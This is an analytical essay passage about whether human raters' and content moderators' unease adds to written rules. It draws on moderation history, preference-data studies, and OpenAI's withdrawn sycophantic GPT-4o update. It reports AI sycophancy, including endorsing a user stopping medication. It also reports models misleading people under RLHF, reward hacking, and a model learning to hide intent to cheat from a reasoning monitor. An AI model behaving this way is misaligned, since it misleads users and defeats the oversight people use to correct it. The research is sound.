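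The larger limit for moral rating is that these judgments are about merit. Readers vote for stories they like and editors pick stories they think are good, but neither group is deciding whether a story might hurt someone. It is reasonable to expect a gap for moral judgments too, since they depend so much on context, but its size can't be estimated from fiction or mathematics.

### What raters reward

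Studies of raters' choices between chatbot answers come closer to AI training. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that would explain such choices in seven datasets, without deciding in advance what those features might be. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using a few of 32 possible features, typically about four. A language model put each feature into words, and the researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to recognise the feature in new pairs.

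A reward model trained on the full answers predicted better than guessing, and these few nameable features gave, on average, 67% of that improvement. This isn't directly comparable with the 57% for story votes, because the methods differ and Movva and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for further features. The reward model could predict the remaining third, so it isn't noise, but a longer list of nameable features might account for some of it.

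One dataset included raters' written explanations of their choices, which the researchers compared with the features. For 60% of the pairs, the explanation matched at least one feature that applied to the pair. When the researchers substituted features that didn't apply, 33% matched by chance. Raters therefore often know something about why they made their choices.

Several of the features are ones few developers would want to reward. The table lists some of them, with the change in an answer's chance of winning after the researchers adjusted for length.

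| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualification | +8 points |
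| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |

LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between two AI answers. Its visitors disliked refusals so much that they often voted for toxic content instead. The raters behind HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, by contrast marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. When researchers corrected the harmful votes in the LMArena data and trained a model on the result, the model's score on a safety test rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

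An overall judgment can contain a good deal that written criteria miss, and some of it should be left out. LMArena voters are free to follow their own reactions, and many were irritated when a model refused a request. A guideline against rewarding dangerous answers would rightly have removed that preference, even though it was real and consistent. This also complicates the argument that raters' unguided reactions make AI systems safer, because raters may object to the safeguard instead of the harm.

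The study finds associations but doesn't establish what causes them. For example, visitors may disfavor refusals partly because refusals tend to contain little information. Some preferences in the table are also hard to classify as mistakes. Someone who wants a cheap holiday may have no use for advice about eco-friendly hotels.

### Overall judgments that excuse

Raters sometimes accept things that the rules prohibit, although people who defend raters' intuitions usually have in mind a rater who objects to something the rules allow. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 online workers from each of two groups judged every one of 2,000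 images or comments.

One group never saw the code and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person ticked any of them. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. The two procedures should give the same result, since an item breaks the code exactly when it has at least one of the features. But the people who judged the violation directly were more lenient. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

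The researchers ruled out several explanations. Telling the first group what the features were for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, had no significant effect, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone.

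A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability $p$ that a dog counts as "large". Let $a$ be the cost of wrongly declaring a violation and $b$ the cost of wrongly letting one pass. Declaring a violation has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and letting the dog pass has an expected cost of $pb$. The rater should therefore declare a violation only if:

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

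If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds. A rater who is 60% sure that the dog is large would then tick "large" on a factual form but find no violation. The overall judgment includes how bad the rater thinks it would be to evict the dog wrongly, which the tick leaves out.

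This leniency matters when training models. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the factual answers declared more violations than people did. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from discarding at least half of the training data. A developer who asks raters only whether listed features are present, and then applies a rule, may build a system harsher than any of the raters intended.

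The lenient group had the written code to read, so it wasn't relying on unguided intuition. It also reported 11 of the 12 prohibited features less often, so the wish to be fair seems to have influenced what people said they saw. Allowing a borderline skirt does little harm, but the same habit could let through a threatening message that a rater was only 60% sure about. The study can't show whether the leniency was wise, because it uses people's direct verdicts as the standard to reproduce and has no record of what any item led to.

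### When criteria conflict

Even complete and accurate criteria may not settle which of two answers is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. A rubric has four criteria: names two options, mentions cost, selects one option, and uses at most 12 words. The longer answer meets the first two and the shorter answer meets the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the shorter answer wins by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric doesn't favor either answer.

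The researchers use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner anyway, without saying what trade-off the choice relied on. The term refers only to the undeclared trade-off, whatever produced it, so it doesn't imply that the judge's own values filled the gap. For a person they may often do so, as with the psychiatrists who put different weight on avoiding harm and on keeping patients engaged.

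In one test, Pan and colleagues gave six AI judges the results on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions banned majority voting. On 1,345 conflicts where neither answer could win under this rule, the judges named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, 577 choices stayed the same, and all of them went to the answer that won on more criteria. The judges had counted criteria despite the ban, which looks more like a habit than a moral outlook.

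AI judges that reason at length before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But better reasoning doesn't supply a trade-off that the rubric's writers left out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, compared the texts of answers under a rubric that stated no trade-off, it picked a winner without stating its premise in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Rubric writers can avoid the problem by setting fixed weights, as in the reward formula of Gunjal and colleagues. Others can then inspect the value judgment, but the weights may still be wrong. Fixed weights may also reduce accuracy, since Gunjal and colleagues' method did best when the judge gave a single overall score instead.

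In the same paper, Pan and colleagues analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which raters scored pairs of AI answers on separate criteria and also said which they preferred overall. When a rater's own scores put one answer ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, the rater's overall preference went against those scores only 0.6% of the time. When the rater's scores were replaced with the average of other raters' scores for the same 2,707 comparisons, the figure rose to 28.8%. Much of what seems to be missing from a set of criteria may therefore be disagreement about how well an answer meets them.

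If a rater felt that something was wrong with an answer but couldn't fault it on any criterion, their scores should contradict their preference. The 0.6% could mean that such raters are very rare. It could also mean that they lowered a score on some criterion to match their overall impression, which is known as the halo effect. In that case, the dataset does include their unease, but under an unrelated criterion.

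## How content moderation moved from gut judgment to rules

Facebook's early moderators could delete a post without naming what was wrong with it, whereas raters who can't name a fault in an answer often have to stay silent or take marks off under some other heading. For *The New Governors* (2018), Klonick interviewed people who built the moderation systems of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. One of them, Charlotte Willner, recalled that most of her training at Facebook amounted to the instruction "Feel bad? Take it down." Moderators also had a list, about a page long, of things to delete. Her husband Dave Willner, who later wrote much of the rulebook that replaced this list, remembered entries such as "Hitler and naked people" with no explanation of why they were there.

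Within a few years, Facebook was training its moderators to set their feelings aside. Nobody seems to have recorded which posts led to harm, so we can't say how well those feelings had predicted it. We do know some of what went wrong before and after the change.

### From one page to more than eighty

Lawyers distinguish standards from rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A standard lets the person enforcing it consider the circumstances, but it also leaves more room for their prejudices. A rule is easier to enforce and depends less on whim, but it will penalise some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones.

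In 2006, a team of ten at YouTube worked in shifts from something close to a standard, a one-page list that included animal abuse, blood and nudity. The following year, YouTube took down an untitled video of a brutal attack on an Egyptian protester. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at YouTube's owner, Google, had no way of knowing what it was. When she learned that it was important evidence of a human rights abuse, she restored it and added an exception to the ban on violence. Anyone sickened by the video had correctly sensed that something terrible was happening, but the harm was in the attack, and keeping the video down would have helped to conceal it.

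Between May 2009 and May 2011, uploads to YouTube rose from 20 to 48 hours of video a minute. The company had outsourced much of its moderation by then, and it gave moderators a booklet of detailed rules and exceptions.

Facebook changed for similar reasons. Its early users were mostly American college students, and many of its moderators had only recently graduated, so the two groups' instincts probably matched fairly well. Then the site spread to many more countries, and the company began using moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad, many of whom worked for contractors. Dave Willner pointed out that even forty college students told to delete all racist speech wouldn't agree on what was racist. In 2009 he wrote most of the first rulebook, which was about 15,000 words long and later grew to more than 80 pages. He tried to remove every instruction that depended on a moderator's values or feelings.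 He said you can tell people to delete photos with orange hats, but not photos with ugly clothes.

Facebook's rule on threats was typical. Jud Hoffman, the company's global policy manager, and his team listed four details that make a threat credible, which were a time, a place, a method and a target. Moderators had to remove any post that gave at least three. A leaked manual from one of Facebook's contractors gives the example of someone who says he will stab a named woman at a fraternity party, which supplies a method, a target and a place. Moderators in Dublin and Hyderabad should reach the same decision on that post. But the rule would not require them to remove a message that named only its victim, even if it terrified her and alarmed every moderator who read it.

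In 2010 or 2011, Facebook gave a group of new moderators in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman saw a spike in incorrect decisions, including the removal of pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

This is the closest Klonick's history comes to a test of what happens when guidelines invite gut reactions, and the reactions did badly. But "incorrect" meant contrary to Facebook's policy, and Klonick describes the values behind that policy as distinctly American. Many people in India might have agreed with the moderators. The episode is good evidence that a small group's discomfort is a poor basis for removing pictures worldwide, but weaker evidence that the moderators were mistaken, since they may simply have had different values from the people who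 wrote the policy.

### Two photographs that broke the rules

After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, several news outlets published a photograph of a man in a wheelchair with one leg torn open below the knee and a long piece of bone exposed. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Klonick, 2018) describes how Facebook's policy team handled it. The team's shorthand for gore was "insides on the outside". One version of the photograph cropped out the leg and another showed it from further away, but the close version clearly broke the rule, so moderators were required to remove it. One team member argued that if this was the company's definition of gore, it made no difference that this happened in Boston. Senior executives disagreed and restored the posts because the picture was newsworthy.

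In September 2016, the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it for nudity and suspended Egeland's account. Tarleton Gillespie's book *Custodians of the Internet* describes how the newspaper *Aftenposten* then put the photograph on its front page with an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and how Facebook removed the photograph again when many Norwegians, including the prime minister, reposted it. Hours after the letter appeared, Facebook's chief operating officer said the company had made a mistake and would rewrite its rules.

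Each rule had worked as intended. It applied to a visible feature, exposed bone or a naked child, whatever the reason for showing it. But a moderator who deleted whatever felt bad might well have deleted both pictures too, because they are very hard to look at. The people who wanted them restored also judged that the pictures mattered. The two cases count against applying rules rigidly, but they don't show that gut feeling would have done better.

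Ordinary objections could achieve little. Klonick, drawing on a conversation with Dave Willner, thinks Facebook had probably removed the napalm photograph thousands of times before. As far as she knows, Facebook had never restored it, because the people affected had not included a famous author, a prime minister or a newspaper editor. Some of the moderators who removed it may have doubted the decision. If Facebook had counted those doubts, it could have discovered the problem without a scandal.

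### Violence and blackface that stayed up

In 2018 a reporter for the British programme *Dispatches* worked undercover at Cpl Resources, a company in Dublin that moderated posts for Facebook. According to Business Insider, moderators could ignore a post, delete it or mark it as disturbing, which left it on the site but restricted who could view it. One video showed a man punching and stamping on a screaming toddler. The Jersey Evening Post reports that moderators marked it as disturbing, so users had to click to watch it.

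A Cpl employee told the reporter that videos of people beating, kicking or burning children always got this label and that moderators never deleted them. AdNews' *Inside Facebook moderators turn blind eye to child abuse hate speech* adds that a video of the severe abuse of a little boy had stayed up for six years despite users' reports. When the campaigner Nicci Astin reported such a video, Facebook replied that it did not violate the company's terms. A trainer said that Facebook wasn't reporting old videos of domestic abuse to the police. That weakens a possible defense of leaving them public, which is that they could help the police find the child, as keeping up the Egyptian video helped document an abuse.

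The label let moderators record that a video was disturbing, but it didn't lead to removal. It also isn't evidence of what they thought should happen, because they were instructed to apply it. Facebook said the practices were "mistakes" and did not reflect its policies.

The information scholar Sarah Roberts interviewed a moderator, under the pseudonym Max Breen, who reviewed videos for a large American technology company. The company did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. Breen thought this was wrong and repeatedly argued against it in policy meetings. By his account, his superiors always let him speak but never changed the policy.

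### Escalation, newsworthiness and the spirit of a policy

Platforms built several ways to handle cases that the rules got wrong. The most routine is escalation, in which a moderator passes a post to someone more senior. When Klonick was writing, Facebook had three tiers of moderators. The lowest did most of the daily reviewing and could remove a post, leave it up or escalate it. The middle tier was made up of supervisors and specialists, and the top was mostly lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. A former supervisor told Klonick, "If I had doubts on something, I'd just send it up the chain."

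That supervisor didn't have to name a broken rule, so unexplained discomfort with a post could be enough to escalate it at least one level. Facebook also often gave the same post to several moderators and sent it to the middle tier if their verdicts differed. Disagreement therefore led to another review, whereas a majority vote would have discarded the minority's view. This procedure could not catch a bad rule that every moderator applied correctly, because their verdicts would agree.

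A newsworthiness exception lets a post stay up even though it breaks a rule. Facebook made a few of these exceptions after the Boston bombing and adopted a general one in 2016. *Facebook v. Sullivan* describes how employees decide each case individually, weighing the value of letting people speak against the risk of harm. Most of the decisions concern nudity. After making several exceptions for pictures of naked protesters, Facebook changed its policy to allow such pictures.

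Some of the policy staff disliked the newsworthiness exception from the start. They had spent years making decisions consistent, and they feared that "newsworthy" would usually mean newsworthy to Americans. Others objected to how executives used the exception. Before the 2016 US election, employees who wrote and enforced the rules protested that Donald Trump's posts about banning Muslims from entering the country appeared to break the policy on hate speech. Zuckerberg overrode both the rule and the employees' reaction, keeping the posts up on the grounds that Trump was a public figure and the posts were newsworthy.

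Meta, Facebook's parent company, can also depart from the wording of a rule to follow its purpose, which it calls a "spirit of the policy" allowance. In 2022 a medical trade union in Sri Lanka used Facebook to ask for donations of medicines during the country's financial crisis. The rules banned requests for pharmaceutical drugs, but Meta left the post up because the ban wasn't meant for such cases. Its Oversight Board agreed with the result in 2023 but criticised the company for making exceptions under a policy that users didn't know existed. To justify such an exception, somebody has to explain what the rule is for and why the post doesn't threaten that purpose, so a moderator's feeling that a removal is wrong can only start the process.

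### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Exceptions of this kind deal with unusual posts, but they are less useful when the written policy explicitly permits something that most people would find wrong. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story from August 2025, describes an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children they were attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

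According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was real. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Meta left in other passages that Reuters had questioned. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek found this puzzling and told Reuters that producing such material is morally different from letting a user post it.

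A contractor who rejected a romantic reply to a child would have been misapplying these guidelines. Checking raters against the guidelines would therefore have trained them to ignore a reaction that Meta later agreed was right.

The Reuters story doesn't mention any reviewer or rater objecting, but senior staff objected to related products. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic AI companions that represented minors. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed because "it sexualizes minors". Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that generative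 AI managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively. It said the documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic companions. The messages are about products and don't show that Sinha or Davis ever objected to the passage in the written rules.

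The drafts of Meta's standards may contain a fuller answer. If a reviewer questioned the passage, the drafts might include the comment and someone's reason for rejecting it. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, US Senator Hawley (2025) demands every draft and marked-up version of the standards, as well as the guidelines given to evaluators. Senator Markey's office notes in its *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that Meta revised the rules only after the press made them public.

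Sinha and Davis could say exactly what was wrong, and they were senior enough to be heard. A button for flagging unexplained discomfort wouldn't have added much to what they wrote. When a company doesn't act on clear warnings, the problem is its decision-making, which better ways of recording intuition won't fix.

### Raters who question their instructions

Contract raters have much less influence than a head of child safety. OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report on the people who rated answers from Google's chatbot. These raters assessed answers on subjects as different as medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Documents they shared with Bloomberg contained convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, which leaves little time to work out why it seems wrong.

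Google later made it harder for raters to decline a task. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 the company told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise. They now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. One contractor questioned whether this would make the ratings less accurate, since the prompts would no longer go to people who knew more. Google answered that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. The contractor's concern was reasonable, and the change also risked producing the forced answers that Ghafouri and colleagues found so unstable. The note at least let raters admit ignorance, though this would help only if somebody read it.

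Fear of losing work may also keep raters quiet. Levario, a team leader who worked on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic, says in Fortune's *Alphabet AI workers illegally silenced pay complaint alleges* (2025) that workers who "challenge the status quo" face intimidation or dismissal. After Levario circulated a survey about pay and conditions, GlobalLogic restricted the use of its online social spaces. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025) reports that more than 200 of these raters later lost their jobs without warning. Some alleged retaliation for organising and feared that AI systems would replace them.

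These disputes were about pay, working conditions and union activity. They are not evidence that anyone lost a job for calling an answer harmful, or that raters had noticed dangers Google missed. But a rater who has watched colleagues lose their jobs after complaining about pay has less reason to tell a manager that a guideline seems wrong, so raters' silence is poor evidence that the guidelines are good.

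### What rules protect

Defenders of detailed rules can point out that training makes people more consistent. In experiments that Klonick cites, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people legal problems containing politically provocative but irrelevant facts. Judges, and to a lesser degree lawyers, largely agreed on the answers whatever their politics, while law students and the public tended to follow their political views. Klonick infers that moderators can also learn to set aside their cultural reactions. But judges have had years of practice, and a contractor's training course may achieve much less.

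Written rules also give users grounds for appeal, but only if the company hears appeals. When Klonick was writing, Facebook users could appeal the removal of a profile or a page but not of a single post. YouTube and Twitter accepted appeals about individual items.

The case for rules is strongest for speech that many moderators dislike. Facebook apologised in 2011 for removing a photograph of a gay kiss. The leaked contractor's manual allowed kissing "even for same-sex individuals", so moderators who felt disgusted were still supposed to leave the picture up. Under a policy of deleting whatever felt bad, the fate of gay users' photographs would have depended on the feelings of whoever reviewed them.

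However, rules protect unpopular speech only if the people who write them choose to protect it. The same manual banned support for the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that Turkey was fighting, and required moderators to escalate maps of Kurdistan and all attacks on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Facebook applied the ban worldwide.

### Judging the whole system by its errors

A famous photograph is limited evidence about moderation, because a platform that makes millions of decisions will always make some terrible ones. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that because mistakes are inevitable at this scale, people should stop judging moderation one post at a time. She says platforms and regulators should instead ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of mistake they would rather make.

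In Douek's example, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering during the pandemic. Within weeks, its automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital workers, while some scammers' advertisements still got through. Stricter enforcement would have caught more scammers but also blocked more volunteers.

Facebook users were reporting more than a million items a day when Klonick wrote. Most of these items broke no rule, and the reports often came from a quarrel or a difference of opinion. If moderators decided a million cases a day with 99% accuracy, they would still make 10,000 mistakes.

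Suppose that 100,000 of the million items are harmful, and that one policy uses detailed rules alone while the other also tells moderators to remove anything that feels wrong.

| Invented figures | Harmless items removed | Harmful items left up |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules alone | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Rules plus gut feeling | 45,000 | 10,000 |

Adding moderators' gut feeling catches 10,000 more harmful items but also removes 36,000 more harmless ones. This is an improvement only if leaving up a harmful item is more than 3.6 times as bad as removing a harmless one. Most people would accept that trade for videos of child abuse, but not for photographs of kissing, so a platform could reasonably give moderators' feelings more weight in some categories than in others.

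The comparison depends on what counts as an error. If a platform measures mistakes against its own policy, a harmful policy can have an error rate of zero, as Meta's rules on romantic talk with children would have had if every contractor had followed them. Douek's proposal requires platforms to count mistakes, but also to justify their rules by weighing free speech against other interests and to be much more open about their reasoning. Even after justifying a rule in advance, though, a platform still needs to find out what happened to people once it applied the rule.

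No platform is known to have published how often moderators' unease about permitted posts later proved right. Facebook's supervisors checked random samples of moderators' decisions, but they were checking whether the moderators had followed the policy. To test whether unease helps predict harm beyond what the rules capture, a platform would need moderators to mark the permitted posts that worried them, and a record of later harms. A platform that already has escalation queues and records of later complaints could do much of this with fairly little extra work, although complaints are an imperfect measure of harm.

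### When a language model applies the policy

Language models can now apply a written policy directly to posts. In 2023, OpenAI described a way to do this with its GPT-4 model. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples, and the model labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the two sets differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the rule and rewrite it. OpenAI said the method could cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. In January 2025, Meta said it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before it took action.

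In such a system, judgment moves to the people who write the policy, choose the examples and decide which cases a person should still see. They can correct an ambiguous rule much faster than a company could retrain thousands of moderators, but they may also see far fewer posts. Moderators who read posts all day might notice a new kind of cruelty before it has a name, while a policy team that sees only selected examples has fewer chances to do so.

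Which posts people review matters as much as how many. If the model refers only the cases it classifies with low confidence, people will see posts near the boundary of an existing rule. When a post is harmful in a way no rule covers, the model may classify it as acceptable with high confidence and approve it without human review. Fewer people would have to watch videos of abuse, which is a large benefit, but people might never see the posts most likely to make them uneasy in an informative way.

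A random check would reach some of them. Suppose a platform gets ten million posts a day, and one in 10,000 involves a harm that its policy doesn't cover. If people read a random 10,000 posts each day, they will see about one of the 1,000 such posts. In the earlier invented example, raters felt discomfort at 40% of hidden problems and 4% of sound items. At those rates, they would correctly flag one harmful post every two or three days and raise about 400 false alarms a day. Reviewing flags one at a time would be nearly hopeless. The platform would do better to group similar flagged posts and look for a cluster that keeps growing, or to have a language model search all ten million posts for more like the ones that made people uneasy.

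## Raters' unease in the testing and training of AI models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had done well in scored tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI withdrew it within days for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

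### The GPT-4o update

The company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four main kinds of check before a release:

- Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on its personality in conversation.
- Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time they mostly covered users trying to do harm, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide.
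- In "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the new model at length. They know OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, very well, but they also rely on judgment and taste.
- In A/B tests, a few users get the new model, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up ratings, their choices between answers and how they use it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave these impressions less weight than the good figures.

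The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from those days that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

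OpenAI concluded that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' vibe checks.

The testers' unease pointed to a real problem, but one that the written rules already covered. The Model Spec included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and the testers had absorbed it. OpenAI had failed to measure whether the model followed it. The case therefore shows that testers' unease can reveal a gap in a company's tests. It doesn't show that guidelines had removed the information, or that the testers had found a kind of harm nobody could name.

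These testers also had advantages that most raters lack. They designed models for a living and knew how earlier versions normally behaved. A contract rater who sees two answers for three minutes has far less to compare them with.

We know about the testers' doubts because the release went badly. In its account, OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If every new version seems slightly off to some tester, that feeling is not a reason to stop a release.

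An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that some testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When testers are uneasy, the odds of a serious fault are:

$$\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.12$$

That is a probability of about 11%, so the testers would be wrong nearly nine times in ten. Delaying the release would still make sense if a faulty release did more than about eight times as much damage as a needless delay, which it easily might with hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, so even a complete record would have been too short to estimate these rates well.

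### When approval becomes the target

Users' thumbs-up ratings were also quick reactions that required no explanation. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward when it trained the April update. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One gut reaction therefore helped cause the fault that another had hinted at, though it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Georgetown Law also cites OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

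The two groups probably reacted differently because the users were the ones being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not what happened to the relationships, and some participants may have been in the right.

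A developer can learn something from approval as long as good answers get more of it than bad ones. If users approve of 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, a thumbs-up doubles the odds that an answer is good. Suppose the developer then trains the model to win thumbs-up. The model can do this by giving better answers or by flattering users, and both earn the same reward. If flattery is easier to learn, users might end up approving of 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. A thumbs-up would then raise the odds by only about 6%, even though users approve of more answers than before.

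Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Real preferences are expensive to collect, so they used one large model, the "gold" model, to stand in for them. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments, then trained language models to score well with the imitations. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the imitation's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed the formula:

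$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. The gold-standard score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and more training then lowers it. A developer who sees only the imitation's score can't tell when the model has passed the peak. The experiment had no human raters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how soon real approval would stop being useful.

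Human raters can make the problem worse if they believe confident mistakes. In a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, which Georgetown Law describes, models trained to predict people's preferences often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over an accurate one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Training the model on approval did not make it better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

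Raters might feel some unease about a wrong but persuasive answer, and developers could add that unease to the reward as a penalty. The model could then learn to avoid harm, or to do harm in a way that bothers nobody. OpenAI researchers reported a close parallel in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one AI model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model being trained eventually learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

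A developer who wants testers' unease to stay informative therefore has to keep it out of the training reward. This protection is incomplete, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until testers stop complaining is also selecting for models that don't trouble testers, though more slowly than training would.

### What developers did next

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, problems with personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try new models early. In July 2025 Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

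OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, the problem its testers had vaguely sensed in April. Its system card for GPT-5, the technical report released with the model in August 2025, describes how the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In early measurements on real traffic, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. These figures may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI measured it itself and had trained the model to score well.

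Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. It then made GPT-5 warmer and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. People can reasonably want a friendly chatbot, but friendliness may be hard to separate from agreement. In a 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on factual and medical tasks. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad.

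Anthropic has used staff impressions to help decide what a model can do. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic used this as evidence that the model was below a threshold for stricter precautions. Anthropic asked everybody the same question and counted the answers, so the survey was more systematic than a vibe check. However, it covered the model's abilities rather than any sense that its behaviour was wrong.

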